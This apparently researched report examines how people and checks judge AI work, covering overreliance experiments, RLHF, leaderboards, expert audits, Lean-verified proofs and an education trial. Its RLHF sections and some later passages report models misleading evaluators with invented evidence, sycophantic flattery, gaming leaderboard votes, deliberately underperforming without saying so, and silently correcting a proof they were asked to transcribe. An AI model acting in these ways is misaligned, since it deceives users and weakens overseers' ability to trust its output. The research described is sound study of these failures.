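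Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), economists at the University of Bayreuth in Germany, tested whether AI could persuade people to choose a clearly worse investment. The experiment had 3,700 participants and used fictional savings plans (University of Bayreuth, *How AI Influences Financial Decisions*, 2026). Participants chose between two funds tracking the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome (Evidence Investor, *When AI financial advice misleads by design*, 2026). When the researchers instructed a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling participants that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

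This is better evidence of overreliance than the experiments by Musso and Kappes, because one option was plainly worse and participants could in principle have seen that. But the chatbot was built to mislead. One that wasn't would make mistakes in no particular direction and wouldn't argue for them so persistently.

### Why confidence rises or falls

*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment in which 440 people received AI advice that disagreed with their own judgment. Their confidence fell, and it fell more among those who rejected the advice.

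Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chat before they had any answer of their own, and Marcoccia and colleagues' participants often had no idea about the film. For many of them, the AI supplied an answer without contradicting one they already held, which may be why their confidence rose. If so, people who correctly reject bad advice may end up less sure of themselves than people who accept it, and anyone who uses a colleague's confidence as a guide could be misled.

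The explanations that come with AI answers may also raise confidence. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised confidence but made people no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the puzzle experiments, every answer came with a short explanation and no group saw the answers alone, so part of the increase in confidence could have come from the explanations rather than the answers.

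### Medical decisions by the public

In most of the experiments above, the researchers controlled what the AI recommended. In ordinary use, its answer depends on what the person tells it. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this kind of use in a randomised study published in Nature Medicine in 2026. They gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some could use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

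When given the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the group that did not use the models.

People often left out symptoms that a doctor would have asked about, and when a model mentioned a relevant condition, they didn't always include it in their own answer. A man who asks a chatbot about taking ibuprofen for back pain, but doesn't think to mention that he takes warfarin, may get advice that is sound for most people but dangerous for him.

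Surrender doesn't explain this result, because a participant who had pasted in the whole scenario and copied the reply would have done far better than most did. The study also gives a reason not to judge a chatbot's usefulness from its test scores alone, since the models' knowledge of medicine was much better than the help people got from them. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask more follow-up questions, which would address part of the problem, but the study didn't test them.

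### Programmers' estimates of their own speed

People can also misjudge how much AI has helped them, even on work they know well. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who maintained open-source software. The programmers listed 246 tasks in projects they already worked on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

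The programmers' tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had shortened it by 20%.

These specialists could read and run the code, so they were well placed to judge the AI's work, but they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Waiting for a model may also feel easier than typing, and people may mistake less effort for less time. The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%.

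METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, used newer tools and more programmers. For programmers from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because some programmers no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI, and others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

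## Experiments on training models to win human approval

The experiments so far treat an AI's answers as given and measure how people respond to them. Developers also use people's ratings of answers to train models, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters make the same mistake often enough, the model can learn to exploit it.

### How raters' choices become a training target

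RLHF starts with raters, who see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score, so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

*P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))*

Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. The last step trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

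Suppose raters compare two answers to the man who takes warfarin: the correct warning, written clumsily, and the wrong reassurance, written well. Raters notice the error 40% of the time and choose the warning. The other 60% of the time, they choose the reassurance because it is better written. The formula therefore gives the reassurance a score ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41 points higher than the warning's.

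Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training affects such a lead. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × lead), where β measures how hard the training pushes for high scores. When raters choose the wrong answer 60% of the time, its lead is ln 1.5. If the model wrote both answers equally often before training and β is 5, the odds become 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, so the model gives the wrong answer 88% of the time. If raters had noticed the error and chosen the correct answer 60% of the time, the same training would have cut the wrong answer to 12%.

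The model may also be able to write a polished warning. Raters would prefer this to the polished reassurance whenever they noticed the error, and half the time when they didn't, so it would win 0.4 + 0.3 = 70% of the time and get the highest score of the three. Raters' preference for polish therefore does the most harm when the model can't find the right answer and the honest alternative is an unimpressive "I don't know".

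### Assertiveness and agreement

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident wording hides errors from raters. The researchers gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

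When other crowdworkers rated overall quality, refusing to answer lowered the score far more than a factual error did. Training on such ratings would discourage a model from admitting ignorance, much as the usual tests do. Quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect), though better answers may simply sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues had only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

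Raters may also reward sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To see whether human feedback was responsible, they analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset of raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

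Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The researchers had picked the sycophantic answers from thousands of attempts, so typical ones would probably score lower. Optimising answers for this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

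Raters seem less fond of flattery in newer work. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to measure how much answers agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, and the rest were ties. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest when agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right.

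The exceptions depended on who was rating. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these choices, but training can magnify a weak preference, as it did in the warfarin example.

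*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a similar problem in a real product, an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that it was unreliable. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025. Shapira and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that attributes lapses like this to putting too much weight on short-term preferences in training.

### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

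In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with RLHF and tested whether this made their mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program. Computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

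The researchers tried two reward models for the story questions, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

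| | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy. Evaluators approved more of the work because they had become worse at judging it, although they spent at least as long on it as before. The trained models defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests. One program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

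In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique on the site ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll blame much of this on flaws in the experiment's code. They report that the code cut each story so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded.

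Researchers reran the version that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time giving both the language model and the reward model the whole story. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

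Wen's group replied that the limits were deliberate, because real raters can't read long documents either. That is a reasonable defence of using a reward model that doesn't see the story, although the paper never mentions that it doesn't. But it is a poor reason to hide most of the story from the model being trained, which could then raise its score only by sounding better. The story experiments are good evidence about what happens when neither the model nor its grader has enough information, but weak evidence about RLHF in general.

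The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. In the programming task, the code truncated only about a third of the problem descriptions, so that result is harder to dismiss. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is.

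### Length and style on public leaderboards

Public votes also decide some of the best-known rankings of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into scores, so whatever sways voters can raise a model's rank.

Users tend to prefer longer answers. In a similar ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Nearly nine in ten users in that ranking had a college degree. They also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests they may have taken the delay as a sign of deeper thought. Arena found that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones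 64% of the time.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe a correction called style control, which the site introduced in 2024. It adds a term for style to the formula:

*P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + weight × style difference))*

For length, the style difference is the gap in tokens divided by the two answers' combined length, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The formula has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. Fitting it to all the votes at once gives a strength for each model and a weight for each style feature.

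Suppose model A beats model B in 64% of votes, and A's answers are longer by enough that length alone would win it 60% of votes against an equally strong model. A's lead in log-odds is ln(0.64 ÷ 0.36) = 0.58, and length explains ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) = 0.41 of it. The remaining 0.17 means A would win only about 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

When the site first applied the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In Scale AI's ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth.

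The correction relies on ordinary votes, not on an experiment that varies length alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that style control may take away credit an answer deserves if it is long because it shows its working. A broader objection, made in a chapter of a book published by Manning, is that style has value of its own and can't be separated from content. The lively lectures that raised students' test scores give that view some support. Style control also can't reveal errors that voters missed.

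Some developers have built models with Arena's votes in mind. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The entry was among those that lost rank when Arena controlled for tone and emojis.

Arena no longer relies only on votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it launched a ranking in June 2026 for AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. The ranking scores agents partly on what happens during the task, such as whether the user downloads the files or has to retry. Downloading a file comes closer to relying on it than voting does, but people can download a spreadsheet without noticing that its totals are wrong.

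### Tests, rubrics and help for raters

In programming and mathematics, developers can avoid relying on raters' impressions by rewarding a model when its program passes tests or a proof checker accepts its proof. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward favours bad answers, the check was badly specified. A reward model that predicts raters' judgements accurately can still favour bad answers if the raters favour them.

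The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how much the quality of the tests matters. When the researchers rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, the model made mistakes that fooled people. In a further experiment, they rewarded only programs that passed every test. Accuracy improved, and wrong programs misled evaluators far less often.

Most advice, including advice about back pain, comes with no such test. Developers can instead have an AI grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. To study how this can go wrong, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that sound admirable but might lead a grader to reward agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. Their instructions to Claude didn't mention sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when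 the user is factually wrong".

They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each rubric, and separately with a rubric for the opposite value. The models agreed when they shouldn't have on 39.9% of test prompts after training with the original rubrics, 37.9% with a neutral grader, and 36.9% with the opposite rubrics, so a rubric can slightly reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. In all 20 pairs, the original rubric led to more sycophancy than its opposite, and the average gap grew during training. The effect was small even though the researchers chose the values to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the original rubric led to more sycophancy in some pairs and less in others.

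AI graders can also be swayed by style, as people are. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that AI graders put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring qualities such as accuracy separately improved the AI graders' judgments but not the crowdworkers'. Newer AI graders may do better on both counts.

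Developers can also have an AI help human raters, for example by critiquing the answer or providing extra tests for a program. But Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tried such help on subtle, misleading errors.

The rerun by Chandna and colleagues had a more hopeful result. Their reward still came from a model of human preferences, not an answer key, but accuracy rose by 23 points once that model had access to the story. This may be harder to repeat with medical or legal advice, where no single document contains the answer.

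## Checks by experts and machines of how good the work is

Researchers can't measure whether people spot wrong answers until someone establishes which answers are wrong. Even experts can find this difficult. Physicians' scores for GPT-3's medical answers, for example, seemed to depend on whether the physicians knew an AI had written them.

There are three main ways to judge AI work without relying on a lay reader's impression. Professionals can grade it without knowing who did it, auditors can compare its claims with sources, and in mathematics a computer can check every logical step.

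### Blind grading by professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation compared an AI's version with a human's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie.

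In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons and GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%. OpenAI later reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

Blind grading doesn't remove the influence of appearance. Claude Opus 4.1, which did especially well on formatting and slide layout, came first, ahead of GPT-5, which did especially well on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. The graders weren't necessarily wrong, since layout is part of making a slide deck, but a win doesn't show that the figures on the slides were right. Hiding the author's name also doesn't hide an AI's style, which the trained writers in the fiction experiment seem to have marked down. The experts agreed with one another only about 71% of the time.

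*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including animations, architectural designs and video games. The agents got the same brief and files as the freelancer. Evaluators then compared the two results and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failures were obvious because files were corrupt, videos stopped early or parts of the job were missing.

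GPT-5 took both tests, so its scores show how far apart they are.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Design, animation, audio, games |
| Average time for a human | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Question for the graders | Is it at least as good as a professional's version? | Would a reasonable client accept it? |
| GPT-5's score in autumn 2025 | 38.8% | 1.7% |

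The length of the jobs could explain much of the difference. Suppose GPT-5 gets each hour's worth of work right 87% of the time, and an error in any hour makes the whole job fail. It would then succeed at 38% of seven-hour jobs (0.87⁷) and 2% of 29-hour jobs (0.87²⁹), which is very close to the real scores.

The match is partly luck, though. Half of the freelance projects took 11.5 hours or less, and on the same assumption GPT-5 would succeed at 20% or more of those, which would make its overall score at least 10%. The kind of work must therefore matter too. Models in 2025 were far better at writing a memo than at animating a character. The freelance project scores are now more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

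Both tests also give the model a clear brief, which real users often don't. In the Oxford study of medical decisions, people got far less information out of the models than the models could provide, and a test built on well-written briefs would miss that problem. Graders also see only the work a model produced, which may not be the best it could do. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had produced worse work than it could on some tasks, without any indication in its output.

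### Audits against sources

An auditor can check factual claims one by one, as lawyers do when they search a database for a cited case and find that a chatbot invented it. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised such an audit for news. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in June and July 2025.

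According to the full EBU/BBC report, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, though not all of those answers were false. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers and included attributing incorrect claims to a broadcaster. In its press release, the EBU (2025) put the share with major accuracy problems at 20%. ASIS, an association of security professionals, notes that 81% of answers had some problem if minor ones are included. A headline could fairly use any of these figures, but 20% is closest to what most readers would mean by a wrong answer.

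Results also varied widely between products. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with fewer than 25% for each of the other three. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged (4 × 31 − 72) ÷ 3 ≈ 17%.

The audit has weaknesses as a measure of competence. The journalists knew they were grading AI, and they work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences. The same journalists didn't grade news summaries written by people, so it's unclear how much of the 81% reflects AI and how much reflects strict marking. An answer that faithfully repeats a mistaken article can also pass an audit against sources.

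Still, the journalists could check things that most readers wouldn't, and they recorded problems with presentation separately from factual errors. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the audit lists "over-confident tone" as a separate failure.

AI assistants were already improving when the audit came out. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in a February 2025 BBC study to 37% in the audit. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which it needs to do for the results to describe the assistants people now use.

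### Answering correctly every time

Most tests ask each question once, so they can't distinguish a model that always answers correctly from one that usually does. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 easy questions, grouped in families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

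The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and across the variants in a family, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. The lower score is therefore a measure of what a 3% error rate means for somebody who uses the model all day, more than evidence of a new weakness. A few good answers in a row are weak evidence that the next will be good, although that is how most people come to trust a chatbot.

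Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for failures, keeping a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The man on warfarin therefore can't use their results to estimate how often a chatbot will be wrong about his medicines. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and he is asking about text. Most people could catch these visual mistakes by looking at the picture, but lay readers had little chance of noticing the mistakes in the medical and legal experiments.

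The answer keys used to grade models can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. A physicist who answered every question correctly would therefore score at most 83 out of 99, or 84%. A model could score higher only by matching some of the key's wrong answers. The reviewers chose questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may be lower in the rest of the exam.

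### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proofs can be checked much more strictly. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are so many steps. In Lean, a language designed for this, an author writes a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows.

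On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The volunteers' work covered four points:

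- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not some similar one.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

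In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein describes his own checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel, written independently of Lean's, checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and results and found no errors.

None of this required anyone to trust Claude or find the proof persuasive. Alpöge's employer gains from the result, but that doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts a step. The proof also has almost no surface appeal. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has since drafted a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of AI. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims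 but doesn't yet prove any of them outright, so for now the Lean code is the only complete proof. Mathematicians have established that the proof is right before they can follow it, whereas Dr Fox's audience enjoyed a lecture that had no content.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, doubts that formal verification removes the need for trust. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says he believes results checked in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it himself. Most people, including most mathematicians, will never run the code and will rely on what others report about it.

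But they are relying on something much easier to test than an author's reputation. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, and anyone who finds a failure can show it to everyone else. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming the usual axioms of set theory. That matters because Lean's own kernel has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through.

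### Errors in human proofs

The same technique can show how good human checking has been. About 100 mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to turn this proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

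Most of the problems found in the published work were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions. But 34 were more noteworthy, and the most substantial was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they took a different route to avoid the flaw. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

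So specialists had accepted a faulty argument, but its conclusion still held. That could be luck, or experts may have a good sense of which results are true even when they miss an error in the proof. Either way, the human work that people compare AI with also contains mistakes that experts missed.

Less formal checks by AI can be useful too. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and a specialist had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in the draft.

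### What a checked proof leaves unchecked

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what its author says it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers solve *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. If someone writes this in Lean for all natural numbers, the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

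An expert can spot Buzzard's example in seconds, but other statements are much harder to read. To understand what Axiom's code proves, somebody would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. This is good evidence that no wrong definition left one of the groups off the list, because the theorem would then be false and the proof would fail. But a mistake that added something extra to the list might go unnoticed, since every simple group would still be on it.

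The label "checked in Lean" can mislead. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counted 290 that came with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, or roughly one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these papers covered the main theorem, but a reader who sees Lean code attached to a paper may well assume that a computer has checked the main result.

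When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it may fix the proof without telling anyone, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof that *x³ − x² − x + 1* is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as *(x − 1)(x + 1)²*, which can't be right because at *x* = 0 the original expression is 1 and the factorised version is −1. The correct factorisation is *(x − 1)²(x + 1)*. ChatGPT was told to write the user's argument in Lean, but it used the correct factors and produced a valid proof. Lean confirms that the theorem is true, but a student who took that as confirmation of the written proof would accept the wrong factorisation.

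Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In one place, OpenAI's paper states a stronger bound than the Lean code proves. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code doesn't verify it. They also prove that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, but this result concerns the hardest possible cases and doesn't estimate how often translation fails in practice. Alpöge's proof avoids such mismatches because it has no written version.

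### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. There is good reason to expect this gap, because developers can train a model directly on whether its program passes the tests or its proof is valid, but for most other work they have to rely on raters or AI graders, which have the problems described in the last section.

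A reliable check also makes a model more useful without making it any better. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in only 1% of its attempts. If a proof checker can pick out a success, 500 independent attempts will produce at least one with probability:

*1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%*

Without a checker, someone has to choose among 500 attempts, nearly all wrong and many plausible. If they can't tell which are right, their chance of picking a correct one is still about 1%. In a milder example from Humanity's First Exam, the top five models solved every family of questions when one success in several attempts was enough, but 85.8% when they had to be right consistently. Users can get close to the first figure if they can recognise the right answer; otherwise the second is more relevant.

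It is harder to establish that AI is improving faster on verifiable tasks than on open-ended ones. AI has made astonishing progress in mathematics, but it also appears to be improving on open-ended work. OpenAI's models went from 39% to 83% in well under a year on GDPval, which consists largely of tasks with no single right answer, and fine-tuning was enough to win over the trained writers in the fiction experiment.

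There is also no common scale for comparing a rise in the share of care plans that nurses prefer with a proof of a 167-year-old conjecture. The scales for open-ended work may even hide progress. A model that wins or ties every comparison with a professional scores 100%, whether its work is slightly or enormously better, and experts disagree with one another often enough to keep most models well below that score. Mathematical proof has no such ceiling, because there is always a harder theorem to prove.

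A task can be easy to check and still be hard for AI. The number of mugs without steam is easy to verify, but good models still get it wrong. According to Torres, Alpöge also needed months of expert guidance to reach his proof, so even the most impressive verifiable result depended on human judgment about what to try next.

The evidence therefore supports a gap in what AI can be shown to do, but it doesn't settle whether the gap in what AI can do is widening. The first gap may matter more to a reader deciding whether to rely on a piece of work. It also appears within ordinary tasks. A pharmacist can look up in a minute whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, but there is no reference answer for whether the man should put up with the pain, try physiotherapy or ask his doctor about changing his medicine. A chatbot may cover both questions in the same three tidy paragraphs.

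## Trials and field tests in education

Pharmacists learn to judge advice about drugs such as ibuprofen by studying. Students now often study with a chatbot open, which may well improve their coursework. But a mark for work done with AI measures what the student and the AI can do together. A pharmacy student could hand in faultless answers about drug interactions and still be unable to advise a patient with back pain who phones the pharmacy.

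Measuring what a student has learned while using an AI tool requires testing her without it. Educational psychologists have long distinguished performance during practice from learning, because making practice easier can reduce how much students retain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data on AI adoption show much more about how people use their existing skills than about whether they are acquiring new ones. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, but researchers relying on such data could easily miss it if it were.

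### Practising mathematics with GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a trial that measured both practice and exam performance among nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic from the course, then students worked through practice problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Both scores counted towards students' grades, which gave them a reason to work at the practice problems but also a reason to copy the answers.

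The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three ways of practising. One group had only notes and a textbook. Another also had GPT Base, a chat window connected to GPT-4 with instructions to help the student solve the problem. The third had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had further hidden instructions. These contained the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and a direction to give hints without giving away the answer.

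This table is based on results from the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Scores are out of 100, and the GPT groups' scores are adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Both chatbots looked successful during practice, when GPT Base raised scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%, and both narrowed the gap between strong and weak students. That narrowing disappeared in the exam. GPT Tutor made no detectable difference to exam scores, and students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot, a loss of 5.4 points out of 100. A simpler comparison that the researchers had registered in advance gave a loss of 3.5 points.

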